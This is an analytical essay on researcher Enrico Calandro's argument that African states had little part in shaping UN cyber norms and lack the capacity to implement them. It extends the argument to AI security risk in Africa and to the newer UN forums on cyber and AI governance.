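# Enrico Calandro's case for African perspectives in global AI and cyber governance

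## Who is Enrico Calandro, and what does he argue?

Enrico Calandro is a digital policy researcher who has spent most of his career studying how African countries connect to the internet, regulate it and secure it. He did most of that work at two institutions in Cape Town: Research ICT Africa, a think tank on technology policy, and the Cybersecurity Capacity Centre for Southern Africa (C3SA), a research centre at the University of Cape Town. His main subject is the international rules on how states should behave in cyberspace. He argues that African governments had little part in writing those rules, and that many of them lack the technical teams, laws and money to follow them. He wants African states to take a larger part in the negotiations and to base their priorities on research done on the continent.

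In one short text from 2022, Calandro and Andrew Rens, a South African legal researcher, make the related argument that the security risks of AI tend to fall on those least able to reduce them, particularly in Africa. Calandro's other publications deal with cybersecurity or, in his earlier years, mostly with internet access.

### From telecommunications to cybersecurity

Calandro came to security from telecommunications. Early in his career he was a trainee at the European Commission and a business developer in the technology sector. He also advised the parliamentary forum of the Southern African Development Community (SADC) on its technology programme, according to CIPESA's biography *Enrico Colandro* (2016), which misspells his surname. He has since studied the SADC region more closely than any other part of the continent.

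In 2010 Calandro won a scholarship to write a doctorate on technology policy and regulation in Africa. According to Research ICT Africa's *Amy Mahan Scholarship second PhD graduate* (2016), he graduated from the University of Cape Town on 19 December 2015 under the supervision of Alison Gillwald, who led the organisation. His doctorate was in business administration, in a programme on reforming and regulating infrastructure.

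His publications from those years deal mostly with access. Africa Portal's *Enrico Calandro, Dr* lists a 2013 study of internet use in eleven African countries, with Christoph Stork and Gillwald, and a 2016 report on public Wi-Fi in South Africa, with Christopher Geerdts, Chenai Chair and Gillwald. A third report, from October 2016 with Nicolo Zingales and Gillwald, is closer to his later concerns. It examines what "multistakeholder" internet governance, in which companies, engineers and civil society groups join governments in making decisions about the internet, means for Africa.

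From 2018 he also held posts in cyber capacity building, which is the aid, training and cooperation meant to give a country the institutions, laws and skills to secure its networks. The Global Forum on Cyber Expertise (GFCE) is an international platform where governments, companies and other organisations coordinate such work. Calandro joined its advisory board in June 2018 and became chair of its research committee in June 2020, according to GFCE's *Enrico Calandro*.

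The Cybersecurity Capacity Centre for Southern Africa (C3SA) opened in March 2020, with Calandro as co-director. Its four partners are Research ICT Africa, the University of Cape Town's Department of Information Systems, the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre at Oxford and the Norwegian Institute of International Affairs. Research ICT Africa's *Cybersecurity Capacity Centre for Southern Africa (C3SA)* describes the centre as a single entry point for research and training in the region, meant to stop donors and agencies from duplicating one another's projects.

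Much of C3SA's planned research used Oxford's Cybersecurity Capacity Maturity Model for Nations. Researchers hold focus groups with officials, companies, academics and civil society groups, and use them to grade a country's policies, laws, skills, technical standards and public awareness. C3SA planned to review six countries. Research ICT Africa's *RIA joins UCT and University of Oxford* (2020) explained that the first review, in Uganda, was scheduled for May 2020 and that the team would have to work entirely online because of the pandemic. Two years later, the centre presented a study of the whole SADC region. It found few comprehensive national strategies and a wide gap between SADC and the rest of the world, according to UCT News' *C3SA to launch the first SADC study on cybersecurity maturity*.

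It is unclear which of these posts Calandro still holds. The UCT News article from March 2022 is the latest dated source that calls him co-director of C3SA. The latest dated sources for his position as senior research associate at Research ICT Africa are the same article and ORF America's *Southern Africa Cyber Policy Dialogue* (2022), which summarizes a meeting where he moderated a day of discussion. C3SA's *Our people* lists him as co-director and Wallace Chigona as director, but the page is undated, as is the GFCE biography that describes him as chair of the research committee.

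The latest dated record of his work is from September 2023, when he gave a presentation at a conference of ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. He was representing Cyber4Dev, an EU-funded project that helped developing countries write security strategies and train technical teams. His slides, *Building Cyber Resilience for Development* (Calandro, 2023), give no job title, and the project ended on 26 January 2024, according to Capacity4dev's *Cyber Resilience for Development (Cyber4Dev)* (2023). The Cape Town centre, C3SA, has continued to operate and scheduled a webinar on cyber safety in South African schools for 1 October 2026. It is safest to treat all his posts as ones he held in the early 2020s and may no longer hold.

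### The UN's rules for cyberspace

His work centres on the cyber norms, 11 voluntary, non-binding rules of responsible state behaviour in cyberspace that the UN General Assembly endorsed in 2015. One encourages states to report vulnerabilities (flaws in software or equipment that an attacker could exploit). Another asks them to cooperate in prosecuting criminals and terrorists who use digital technology, and a third asks them to respect UN resolutions on human rights on the internet. Nobody can take a government to court for ignoring these norms, so they have effect only where governments are willing and able to carry them out.

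States negotiated the norms in a series of small, closed Groups of Governmental Experts (GGEs), which met between 2004 and 2021. Governments without a seat had no part in the drafting. In EU Cyber Direct's July 2020 essay *Partnering with Africa on Cyber Diplomacy*, Calandro counted only nine of Africa's 54 states that had ever held a seat. Egypt, Kenya and South Africa had each served three times.

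The groups were small by design, and most countries outside Africa never sat on one either. South Africa and Kenya, along with Brazil, pressed for more attention to cyber capacity building in the GGE and other forums, according to E-International Relations' *Cyber Diplomacy and the Rise of the "Global South"*. Still, a handful of seats gave the continent little representation, and the other 45 African states had no direct say in the text.

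In 2019 the UN opened a second set of talks, the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which ran in two rounds until 2025. Any member state could attend and speak. Organisations outside government also had some opportunity to be heard. In December 2019 Research ICT Africa submitted a "non-paper", an informal discussion document, to a meeting the OEWG held between its formal sessions. Calandro drew on that document for his 2020 essay.

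The Global Mechanism, a permanent UN forum on the security of information technology, succeeded the fixed-term OEWG. States agreed by consensus to create it, and it held its first substantive plenary in New York in July 2026. EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT security* explains that the forum's mandate is to move from negotiating rules to carrying them out. Before the plenary, Ambassador López said that the forum should be practical and useful to states with very different levels of cyber maturity, the e-Governance Academy reported. Calandro wrote all the texts discussed here before the Global Mechanism existed. But to carry out the norms, the forum has to deal with his main worry, which is that many governments are not yet able to follow them.

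### The argument in three steps

Calandro begins by arguing that African states were largely absent from two decades of UN talks on cyber norms. He attributes this partly to exclusion, but also to the low priority many African governments gave cybersecurity, since they had fewer people online and other problems to spend money on. In his view, the closed format of the UN's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) used to be a fair excuse for staying away, but the Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG) removed it. Part of his case is therefore addressed to African governments themselves.

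He then turns to what the rules require. To report vulnerabilities, a state needs people who can find them, usually in an incident response team (CSIRT), which detects, reports and handles cyber attacks, often for a whole country. To cooperate in prosecutions, it needs laws that cover the crime and institutions that enforce them. Calandro accepts that the norms are "feasible in principle" but objects that they do not always reflect the position of countries with little money and few specialists.

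Calandro's essay leans towards the view that the rules fit African states badly because so few of those states helped to write them. But on his own account, scarce resources and competing priorities also kept many governments out of the talks. A lack of capacity could therefore explain both the low participation and the trouble with implementation, and a GGE with more African members might have produced much the same norms. Calandro seems aware of this difficulty, since he asks whether Africa is unfit for the norms or the norms are unfit for Africa, and answers that the question is hard to settle when African states have taken so little part.

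Calandro writes that nobody disputes African governments' need for help with cyber capacity building, but that so far this help has mostly gone from donor to recipient and been based on the donor's assumptions. As a remedy, he wants local experts to do empirical research on what their countries need, with foreign partners where useful, and African governments to take the results into international negotiations. Aid would continue, but recipients would help set its terms.

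C3SA looks like an attempt to put this into practice, since it is based in Cape Town, has local researchers and assesses African countries' needs. But two of its four partners are European, and its main instrument comes from Oxford. In the Cyber4Dev slides, Calandro recommends that capacity-building projects outside the EU use the EU's cybersecurity skills framework to design their courses and advice, partly to support the EU's ambition to be a "global reference body" in the field. This fits his argument less well, because a framework written in Europe is an odd starting point if priorities are supposed to come from local research. A common vocabulary of skills may well be useful, though, and slides for a European agency's conference are a poor guide to his views as a whole.

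### The texts behind the case

Four texts carry the argument, and Calandro wrote three of them with other people:

- **2019, with Nils Berglund:** a paper on cyber capacity building in SADC.
- **2020, alone:** the essay on African states and cyber diplomacy, which the EU Cyber Direct project published on its *Directions* blog.
- **2022, with Andrew Rens:** a concept note on AI and security, Research ICT Africa's *AI risk and cybersecurity*.
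- **2023, with Moliehi Makumane:** a book chapter on responsibility in cyberspace and South–South cooperation, meaning cooperation among developing countries as equals, without conditions set by donors.

Makumane, who is listed first on the 2023 chapter, had been a senior adviser in the GGE for South Africa's foreign ministry and had then led the country's negotiating work in the OEWG, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Moliehi Makumane*. The chapter is therefore at least as much the work of a former negotiator as of an academic observer, and its proposals are not Calandro's alone.

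Only the 2022 note is about AI, and unlike the other three documents, it is a concept note, which sets out planned research. Calandro and Rens say they will classify the ways AI can threaten security and compare the standards and capacity African countries have with what they would need. They state their claim about who bears the risk at the outset, without data or a worked case. The only work they cite in the text is by Creese, evidently Sadie Creese, whom the University of Oxford identifies as the founding director of the Oxford centre that helped set up C3SA. The claim may still be right, but they offer it as a starting point for research.

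In March 2022, Research ICT Africa also published a longer post from the same project, *As global cyber conflict breaks out, AI technologies bring new risk*. Whole sentences match the concept note almost word for word, and a remark about the OEWG closely follows one in Calandro's 2020 essay. But the post is unsigned, so points that appear only there, such as its advice that African states should buy only open-source AI, count as the organisation's views, not his.

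## Why does he say the UN's cyber norms fit African states badly?

Calandro compares what governments should do under the cyber norms with what African governments had available. In his 2020 essay for EU Cyber Direct, he reported that only 14 of the continent's 54 states had a national cybersecurity strategy, 22 had a national incident response team (CSIRT), and 15 had no specific legal provisions for fighting cybercrime and handling electronic evidence. He took the CSIRT count from AfricaCERT, an association of African response teams. Only 13 of the 22 teams belonged to FIRST, the worldwide forum through which such teams exchange information.

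The last figure also means that 39 states already had some cybercrime law. Legislation had spread faster than the institutions needed to apply it, which fits Calandro's complaint that unclear institutional arrangements leave many laws unenforceable. He therefore thinks the norm on prosecuting criminals and terrorists is unworkable in many countries.

These counts date from 2020, and some are probably too low now. The Media Foundation for West Africa (2022), a press freedom organisation, wrote that most African countries still had no up-to-date strategy. In July 2026 Malawi told the Global Mechanism that it had a national response team and others for particular sectors, according to the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), an automatic transcript. Côte d'Ivoire said it had a national security agency and a response team, and was still working on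 teams for individual sectors. So some states have built the institutions that Calandro found missing, but a few national statements do not provide a new count for the continent.

### Reporting vulnerabilities

The norm on reporting vulnerabilities also asks states to share information about available fixes. Calandro objects that all this takes technical capacity. Somebody has to find the flaw, or receive a researcher's report of it, and check that it is real. They then have to contact the company that makes the product and warn the banks, hospitals and ministries that use it. By Calandro's count, 32 African states had no national CSIRT to do this work.

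He also worries that sharing information could make a poorly defended country less safe. He does not explain how, but it is fairly easy to infer. When a company publishes a fix, attackers can study it to find the flaw and then target anyone who has not installed it. A country with few technicians takes longer to install fixes, so it stays exposed for longer. If its government also admits that it has no team able to respond, attackers have a reason to try there first.

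This is a reasonable worry about careless disclosure, but a weaker objection to the norm itself. In coordinated disclosure, the person who finds a flaw keeps the details private until the manufacturer has a fix, whereas keeping quiet altogether leaves the flaw in the government's systems.

African governments' own statements at the UN mostly asked for more openness. Egypt and South Africa complained about states that stockpile vulnerabilities in secret instead of having them fixed. The Non-Aligned Movement, a group of developing countries that includes most African states, urged governments to exchange information about flaws and to notify users of serious ones. According to the Media Foundation for West Africa, the African Group, which speaks for the continent's states at the UN, added that countries with large technology companies can exploit weaknesses in products that everyone else has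 to buy. These governments seem to have been less troubled by the norm's requirements than by powerful states ignoring it. Digital Watch's *Breaking down the OEWG's legacy* lists coordinated vulnerability disclosure among the issues that the OEWG talks left largely unaddressed.

### Restraint and human rights

Under other norms, states should not damage, for example, another country's power grid or hospitals. Calandro calls the norms for states with offensive capabilities "largely theoretical" in Africa, because few governments there could carry out such an attack. He knew of no state-backed attack on critical infrastructure launched from the continent. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, keeps a list of state-sponsored cyber operations, and its only African entries were spyware campaigns by Ethiopia against political dissidents abroad and by Uganda against dissidents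 at home.

But a norm of restraint can still suit a state that has no offensive tools, because the state gives up nothing by agreeing to it and gains if stronger states comply. Calandro nearly makes this point when he writes that countries unable to develop such tools are at risk from those that can. He adds that Nigeria, recognising the danger, proposed in the OEWG that states refrain from offensive uses altogether.

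Disputes between African states can also spill over into cyberspace. The Media Foundation for West Africa recounts that in June 2020, a month before the essay appeared, Ethiopia's network security agency said it had stopped an attack by a group based in Egypt. The two countries were in conflict over Ethiopia's new dam on the Nile. The group still broke into about a dozen government web pages and posted threats of war. The account doesn't link the group to the Egyptian government, so this may not have been one state attacking another. But such an incident could inflame a dispute between two African governments, and rules of restraint would then have a practical use for them.

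Calandro gives two explanations for the poor fit on human rights. The first is that the UN's resolutions rest on democratic assumptions that often conflict with the political economy of relatively young states. This explanation concerns what governments want, and he does not develop it. The second, his usual argument about capacity, is that these states' institutions lack the skills and money to implement cyber laws.

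Laws passed in southern Africa suggest that the political explanation matters more. ITWeb Africa's *SADC region urged to rethink its stance on cyber security legislation* (2021) reported a study's conclusion that most SADC countries had drafted and enacted cyber laws that infringe freedom of expression. Botswana, Eswatini, Malawi, Tanzania and Zambia were among those that already had cybersecurity and cybercrime laws, while Lesotho, Namibia, South Africa and Zimbabwe had published drafts. The Media Institute of Southern Africa (MISA), which summarized the same study in its *Report on cybersecurity in SADC and its implications on human rights* (2021), warned of weak oversight of cyber inspectors, internet providers and ministers, and called for the responsible minister to report to parliament.

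Lack of capacity may explain why a poor state struggles to protect its citizens from abuse by others, since courts and regulators cost money. But it is a poor excuse for restricting speech or spying on critics. A government that can draft a law restricting speech could have left the restriction out, and Ethiopia and Uganda had to make an effort to spy on their critics.

Calandro leaves open whether Africa or the norms are unfit, and the answer probably differs from norm to norm. His criticism is much more convincing for norms that require a government to do something difficult, such as handling vulnerability reports or prosecuting criminals across borders, than for norms that only require it to refrain from doing harm.

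### The study of southern Africa

The SADC study that Calandro's centre, C3SA, launched in March 2022 supports the argument about capacity more firmly. C3SA presented it with its partners in Oxford and Norway and with the International Telecommunication Union, the UN's telecommunications agency. The researchers assessed how ready SADC countries were to respond to new threats and how well they could withstand them. Calandro spoke of building capacity across "all dimensions of cyber maturity", which is the language of Oxford's maturity model.

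Besides the shortage of national strategies, the study found few processes for responding to incidents or frameworks for protecting critical infrastructure, according to UCT News. Public awareness of risk was low, and campaigns to raise it were disjointed. The lack of response processes is most directly relevant to the norms, because a state without such processes can do little with a vulnerability report or another country's request for help.

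Calandro said at the time that every SADC country should make a comprehensive strategy a priority, but that having one would not be enough without hard work to implement it. His caution applies to his own figures from 2020, since a count of strategies includes those that nobody follows. Two specialists quoted by the Media Foundation for West Africa also say that many African strategies have little effect, because they lack basic components, leave out important groups and do not keep up with changing threats.

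However, the study covers only the SADC region, which has 16 of Africa's 54 states. It also measures general readiness, so it can show that southern African governments would struggle to carry out demanding norms, but not that different norms would have suited them better.

### Would a treaty work better?

Calandro doubts that replacing voluntary norms with binding treaties is the immediate answer. In his view, an international rule matters only as far as governments can apply it at home, and a treaty is harder to adopt than a voluntary norm because states have to ratify it. Countries short of lawyers, technicians and money will therefore ratify slowly. As evidence, he pointed out that few African states had ratified the Budapest Convention or the Malabo Convention by 2020. The Budapest Convention is the Council of Europe's treaty on cybercrime, which countries outside Europe can also join.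 The Malabo Convention is the African Union's own 2014 treaty on cybersecurity and personal data protection.

Some of the African states most active at the UN disagreed with him. Egypt and Zimbabwe argued for binding rules. South Africa wanted them in the long term, to hold states to account and help settle their grievances. Binding rules have an understandable appeal for a country with weak defences, which can do little when a stronger state breaks a voluntary norm. South Africa's position is closer to Calandro's than it first looks, since he was writing about what would help now and South Africa asked for a "long term view".

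Calandro's example needs updating because the Malabo Convention came into force on 8 June 2023, nine years after its adoption. Only 15 of the African Union's 55 members had ratified it by then. By February 2024 only São Tomé and Príncipe had joined them, according to Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024). Algeria, Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa had still not ratified it. Ratification has been slow and incomplete, as Calandro predicted, though he was wrong if he expected the treaty to fail altogether.

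Egypt and South Africa thus called for binding rules at the UN while staying out of their own continent's binding treaty, the Malabo Convention. These positions may conflict less than they seem to, because the rules they wanted at the UN would mainly restrain other states, whereas the convention obliges a government to change its own laws. Karen Allen's (2022) report for the Institute for Security Studies in South Africa, *Cyber diplomacy and Africa's digital development*, says ratification was slow partly because many governments had struggled to pass the domestic laws and regulations needed to make key parts of the treaty work. This is very close to Calandro's argument.

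Allen adds that some African states regard the Budapest Convention as a "foreign" instrument, which supports the idea that governments are warier of rules they did not write. But African governments wrote the Malabo Convention themselves, and most of the continent had not ratified it ten years later. Morocco joined the Budapest Convention in 2018 but had not ratified the Malabo Convention by early 2024. This counts against the view that the UN's norms fit badly because so few Africans helped to draft them, and makes lack of capacity or political interest the likelier cause.

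Fundi Skweyiya-Gushu comes to much the same conclusion as Calandro in a more recent allAfrica article, *Africa's Cybersecurity Gap Is Not a Treaty Problem* (2026), which argues that Africa has enough legal frameworks but that its police forces, banks and telecommunications companies do not yet work together fast enough. The main example is Operation Serengeti 2.0, a joint operation against cybercrime in which police from 18 African countries and the United Kingdom made 1,209 arrests and recovered $97.4 million between June and August 2025. Skweyiya-Gushu does not dismiss treaties, because investigators still need legal powers and evidence that courts will accept. The operation targeted criminals, so it is limited evidence of how states treat one another, but it shows that African police forces can achieve a good deal together even though few of their governments have ratified the Malabo Convention.

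A global treaty looks unlikely soon. Russia pressed for legally binding agreements at the Global Mechanism's first plenary, according to namib.online's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026). Other states still think the existing framework is sufficient and want it carried out. The Mechanism decides by consensus, so any government can block a text, according to EU Cyber Direct's analysis of the plenary.

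### Exclusion or low priority?

Calandro attributes Africa's absence from the early talks to both exclusion and low priority, but low priority may have mattered far more. Allen found that competing priorities often make cyber diplomacy a "nice to have". She also heard a complaint closer to exclusion from a senior regional official, who said the major cyber powers treat Africans as junior partners who add to a coalition's numbers. Western diplomats disputed this.

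The first OEWG, with its open doors, offers a rough test. If exclusion had been the main obstacle, African governments should have arrived in large numbers. The Media Foundation for West Africa estimated how often they spoke at its three main sessions:

| Session | Interventions by all states | Interventions by African states | African states speaking |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 237 | 20 | 9 |
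| February 2020 | about 260 | 39 | 12 |
| March 2021 | 165 | 18 | 8 |

African states make up about 28% of the UN's members but made between 8% and 15% of the interventions. No African state submitted its own working paper, although Egypt, Gabon and Morocco endorsed a joint one. Egypt, Kenya, South Africa and Zimbabwe together sent eight of the 86 state comments on the draft report.

Exclusion by the UN's formal rules cannot explain these numbers. The foundation's brief lists several problems, including a lack of regional strategies and a lack of capacity and coordination within governments. Weak capacity and coordination are hard to distinguish from low priority, because the size of a ministry's cyber team depends on both what the country can afford and what its leaders think is important. This weakens any claim that others kept Africa out, but not Calandro's point about implementation,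 because a government that had good reasons to neglect cybersecurity will still have trouble following norms that assume it did not.

### African states in the later talks

His description of Africa as largely absent is less accurate now. At its February 2024 summit, the African Union agreed a Common African Position on how international law applies in cyberspace. According to Chatham House, in that position member states accept that the traditional rules of international law apply there and affirm their own duty to follow them. By then, African diplomats had also taken leading roles in the UN's separate negotiations on a cybercrime treaty, with Algeria as chair and Egypt and Nigeria as vice-chairs.

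More African governments spoke in the second OEWG, too. In *Cross-sectional analysis and conclusions*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, Dominioni and Persi Paoli (2026) counted the states that spoke at each of the OEWG's 11 sessions. The number of African states ranged from about 10 to 22, with a notable rise in the middle of the process. Even 22 is well under half of the continent's states. But the count leaves out states that only endorsed a group's statement, and the African Group often speaks for its members, so it probably understates how many governments took some part.

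The African and Arab groups wanted the Global Mechanism to include a group devoted to international law, but it was dropped in the final round of talks, Digital Watch reported. The common position also has few national positions to support it. Kenya is the only African state among the 37 that have published their own views on international law in cyberspace, according to the University of Exeter's *Major new study will empower African nations to harness international law*. Talita Dias, who leads the university's project to help other African governments write theirs, attributes the gap to limited capacity rather than disengagement. The shortage that Calandro described in technical teams therefore seems to extend to legal advice.

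African governments have taken part in the Global Mechanism since the new forum's first organisational meeting in March 2026, where Nigeria spoke for the African Group and Morocco, Senegal and South Africa made their own statements (Digital Watch, *1st meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*, 2026). At the July plenary, several African states made much the same argument as Calandro had six years earlier. Côte d'Ivoire called capacity building a precondition for carrying out the UN's framework, and Rwanda said states could not put the norms into practice without institutions, laws and skilled staff. Malawi and Rwanda insisted that developing countries lacked resources and expertise, not commitment.

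Governments asking for money have a reason to blame a lack of money, and the SADC laws on speech show that political will matters too. But these countries now take part in the talks and still report the same shortages, which suggests that joining the negotiations did not remove the obstacles to implementation.

African states may also struggle to keep up with the forum. Its two thematic groups, one on specific security problems and one on capacity building, hold their first meetings from 7 to 11 December 2026. EU Cyber Direct warns that a delegation too small to cover both groups, or unable to follow a technical discussion in its working language, will be "formally included and practically excluded".

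## Who bears the risks of AI, and who makes its rules?

Calandro's writing on cyber norms deals with negotiations between governments, but in their 2022 concept note for Research ICT Africa, he and Andrew Rens ask who suffers when AI goes wrong. They attribute Africa's heavy share of the risk to an "emerging global political economy of risk", roughly the distribution of money and power that determines who profits from a technology and who is harmed when it fails. They use "AI security risk" to mean security harms from AI that established cybersecurity risk management doesn't cover.

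Suppose a bank in Lusaka buys fraud-detection software from a company in California. The company decides how carefully to test the software and how long to keep fixing it. Skimping on this work saves the company money, but the bank's customers lose money when a criminal gets past the system. The bank cannot inspect or repair the software. The risk therefore falls on people in Zambia, although only the company in California could have reduced it. Calandro and Rens add that some actors benefit from creating such risks.

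Calandro and Rens want to find out who bears the risks, who has the power to reduce them, and at what cost. They think a conventional study of parliaments, ministries and regulators would miss much of that power, because standards bodies and private companies have partly taken over the role of state institutions. A technical standard specifies how a product has to work, and a protocol sets the rules by which machines exchange information. The people who write them make security decisions, without a vote in any parliament, for everyone who later buys the product or connects to the network.

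*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) describes a case from Ghana's latest presidential election that fits this account of private power. A self-described youth organisation was using ChatGPT to write comments for its social media accounts. OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, treated this as an attempt to influence the election and banned the organisation's ChatGPT accounts. OpenAI could act because it could see how people were using its chatbot, while Ghana's authorities depended on a foreign company being willing to look.

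Since the note reports no findings, evidence for its claim has to come from elsewhere.

### How AI can cause security harm

Calandro and Rens planned a taxonomy of AI's security implications that covers AI as a threat, as a target, and as a means of attack or defence. They also include harm without an attacker, such as when people rely too heavily on AI or it fails unexpectedly.

In their view, AI as a threat can be a criminal actor itself or a weapon in armed conflict. The closest African case is from Libya in 2020, where, according to Tombe and Kilungu (2026) in *Priorities for Africa*, forces allied with the Government of National Accord used a fully autonomous drone against the forces of Khalifa Haftar. But people still decided to send the drone, so it could also count as a means of attack. Tombe and Kilungu add that most such weapons now in use in Africa are only semi-autonomous.

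Attackers can also target AI itself, for instance by feeding it inputs that make it give wrong answers. Confirmed African cases are hard to find. Segun and colleagues fear that extremist groups, which have attacked army bases in Nigeria and Mali, could hijack AI-enabled weapons. South Africa's 2024 draft policy framework calls for cybersecurity protocols to protect AI systems.

There is far more evidence of AI being used for attacks. In Ghana, according to Segun and colleagues, fraudsters trick people into sending mobile money by impersonating their relatives with deepfakes (convincing fake audio or video). *AI puts Africa on the cybersecurity front line* (Gibson, 2026) reports Interpol's finding that over half of Africa's recorded cybercrime in 2025 had some link to AI. Calandro and Rens also list disinformation, mass surveillance and political manipulation, which they call soft power. The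 Institute for Security Studies' *Africa Must Prepare for AI-Powered Cyber Threats At Scale* (2026) discusses a threat report by the American AI company Anthropic on people who used its model, Claude, for cyberattacks, surveillance and influence campaigns. The case studies included Kenya, the Central African Republic, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Sudan and Mali.

In cyber defence, Calandro and Rens expect AI to detect and prevent attacks, repair the damage, help investigate cybercrime and perhaps deter attackers. They also think it could support evidence-based cyber norms, policy and legislation. African examples of these benefits are scarce. The closest is from ordinary policing rather than network defence: police in Uganda said that facial recognition cameras had helped them track down and arrest more than 836 suspects. Activists worry about the Ugandan government's human rights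 record, and its critics may see the cameras as a means of mass surveillance.

Segun and colleagues recount that during the war in Tigray, Ethiopia, Meta's automated content moderation failed to flag hate speech and violent posts. Meta had relied on software that did not work well enough in that setting, so the system failed without anyone having to break into it.

A taxonomy of security risks also leaves out some of the largest stakes. Segun and colleagues include jobs, because Kenya, Ghana and other English-speaking countries have spent a decade attracting call centres and other outsourced office work, much of which AI can now do. Outsourcing contributes about $200 million to Ghana's economy. African developers and activists have also found uses for AI that have little to do with cybersecurity. Women's groups in Nigeria, South Africa and Botswana have built tools to support survivors of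 gender-based violence. During Kenya's 2024 protests against new taxes, developers made a chatbot that explained the 300-page finance bill clause by clause, and activists used AI to translate information for people who could not follow it in English.

### Does more of the risk fall on Africa?

The claim that AI security risk falls on those least able to reduce it is true only if African countries are less able to reduce the risk and also bear a disproportionate share of it. There is good evidence that they are less able to reduce it.

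*Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* is a white paper by 25 researchers and practitioners, based on a review of published sources. Its best-known figure is that only 26.8% of African countries (11 of the 41 assessed) showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI. The figure comes from the Global Index on Responsible AI, whose researchers looked in each country for at least one of three things: government frameworks, government actions, and work by groups outside government. Only Kenya had all three. Africa had the lowest average score of any region.

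The index researchers collected their data between November 2021 and November 2023, so the figure is out of date and omits, for example, South Africa's draft framework. It may also overstate what some governments have done, since a country could qualify on the work of outside groups alone.

Africa's shortage of computing power is harder to fix. The continent has less than 1% of the world's supercomputers and about 2% of its data centres, according to Segun and colleagues. This makes it difficult for African researchers to run the large automated tests that show what a leading AI model can do and how it might fail, so they have to rely largely on what companies and foreign institutes publish. When Segun and colleagues wrote in 2025, no African country had an AI safety institute, though Kenya took part in the international network of such institutes.

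Oxford's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre has drafted a National AI Cybersecurity Readiness Metric, which could help compare capacity with need, as Calandro and Rens planned to do. The metric is another British instrument, but the centre discussed the prototype with South African stakeholders before finishing it.

Evidence for the second part, that Africa bears a disproportionate share of the risk, is weaker. Interpol's figure covers only Africa, and the equivalent figure for Europe or Asia could be just as high. Rich countries use more AI and have more money to steal, so they may well lose more in total. A more plausible version of the claim is that the same attack does more lasting damage where fewer people can repair it. In an unsigned post from Calandro and Rens's project, Research ICT Africa pointed out that even Africans without internet access depend on telecommunications, utilities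 and financial systems that are increasingly digital. They can lose these services even if they have never used AI.

The best comparative evidence is a 2018 study of bias that Segun and colleagues cite. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It was wrong for 0.8% of light-skinned men and 34.7% of dark-skinned women. The study did not involve African systems or security, but it shows that one product can work well for some people and badly for others, and that only its makers can fix it.

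In *AI security risk in Africa* (2025), Scott Timcke, a researcher at Research ICT Africa, agrees with Calandro and Rens, arguing that AI security risks disproportionately affect countries with limited technical capacity and fragmented regulation. Timcke adds that weak cybersecurity discourages digital investment and cross-border trade, and recommends revising the Malabo Convention to cover AI. Research ICT Africa made the same claim about uneven risk to a UN advisory body on AI in its *Submission on AI security risk in Africa and global governance*. But Timcke's brief belongs to the same research project as the 2022 note, and Timcke also co-wrote the white paper, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the same conclusion from separate groups would be.

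AI's effect on African countries' security also depends a good deal on who can use the strongest models for defence. If African incident response teams can use them on the same terms as American or European teams, AI might narrow the gap by doing work that the African teams don't have the staff to do. If companies restrict the models to a few trusted customers in rich countries, the gap will probably widen. It is unclear how much access African teams have, so nobody can say whether AI has made African countries less secure overall.

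### From cyberspace to AI

Calandro does not appear to have published anything else on AI. The closest thing to a later statement from him is second-hand, in Timcke's *New Technologies, Old Injustices* (2024), which credits Rens, Calandro and Mark Gaffley with the view that mundane risks are the most susceptible to advances in software. Timcke's example is AI that writes fake correspondence for a large phishing campaign. Timcke, Rens and Gaffley later published an article on cybersecurity without Calandro.

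Calandro argued that Africans need a larger part in making international rules for cyberspace. Applying his argument to AI is a natural inference, but the concept note gives a reason for caution. Governments make cyber norms for their own behaviour, so a seat in the talks gives a government some say over what is being regulated. If companies and standards bodies hold much of the power over AI, as Calandro and Rens believe, a seat at the UN gives a government less say over AI.

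African countries have gained seats. In 2025 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the United Nations, the panel's 40 members assess research on AI's risks and benefits and present their findings to the Dialogue. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* lists members from eight African countries: Burkina Faso, Cabo Verde, Egypt, Ethiopia, Nigeria, Senegal, South Africa and Uganda. By Calandro's count, only nine African states had served on the UN's expert groups on cyber norms by 2020, after 16 years of talks. The comparison is imperfect because the panel's members serve as individuals and do not negotiate. Still, Africans make up a fifth of a body that will shape what governments regard as established facts about AI.

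The General Assembly appointed the panel by 117 votes to two, with Paraguay and the United States against, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel*. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate. Many of the most powerful AI companies are American, so the United States is the government best placed to regulate them, but it rejects the institutions in which African governments have gained a voice.

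The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The UN envoy Amandeep Singh Gill said in a statement published by ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, that every government had a seat at the table. A few weeks earlier, Morocco's ambassador to the UN had called for an inclusive global framework (Whitehead, 2026, *Morocco's UN Envoy Calls for Inclusive Global AI Governance*). The co-chairs' summary counted delegations from 163 countries (CADE, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*), and another account put the number at nearly 170 (EJIL: Talk!, 2026, *Dialogue as Governance*). The UN has 193 members, so even if all 30 or so absent countries had been African, about two dozen African governments would have attended.

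Attendance is a poor measure of influence, though. The African Observatory on Responsible AI, which consulted experts across the continent before the meeting, warned against "symbolic inclusion". It complained that grassroots organisations, speakers of less widely used languages and workers who label data for AI companies have little voice in such forums.

The Dialogue also gave little attention to the risks that concern Calandro and Rens. According to EJIL: Talk!, governments said very little in their statements about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace or security. Universal access to AI was the most promising common ground. Governments were divided on human rights. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay referred to them explicitly, but the joint statement by China and the Group of 77, an alliance of developing countries, did not mention rights, dignity or freedom. The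 African Observatory, by contrast, wanted limits on AI grounded in human rights, ideally in a global convention. Most African states belong to the Group of 77, so the bloc representing them and the African researchers put quite different priorities to the same forum.

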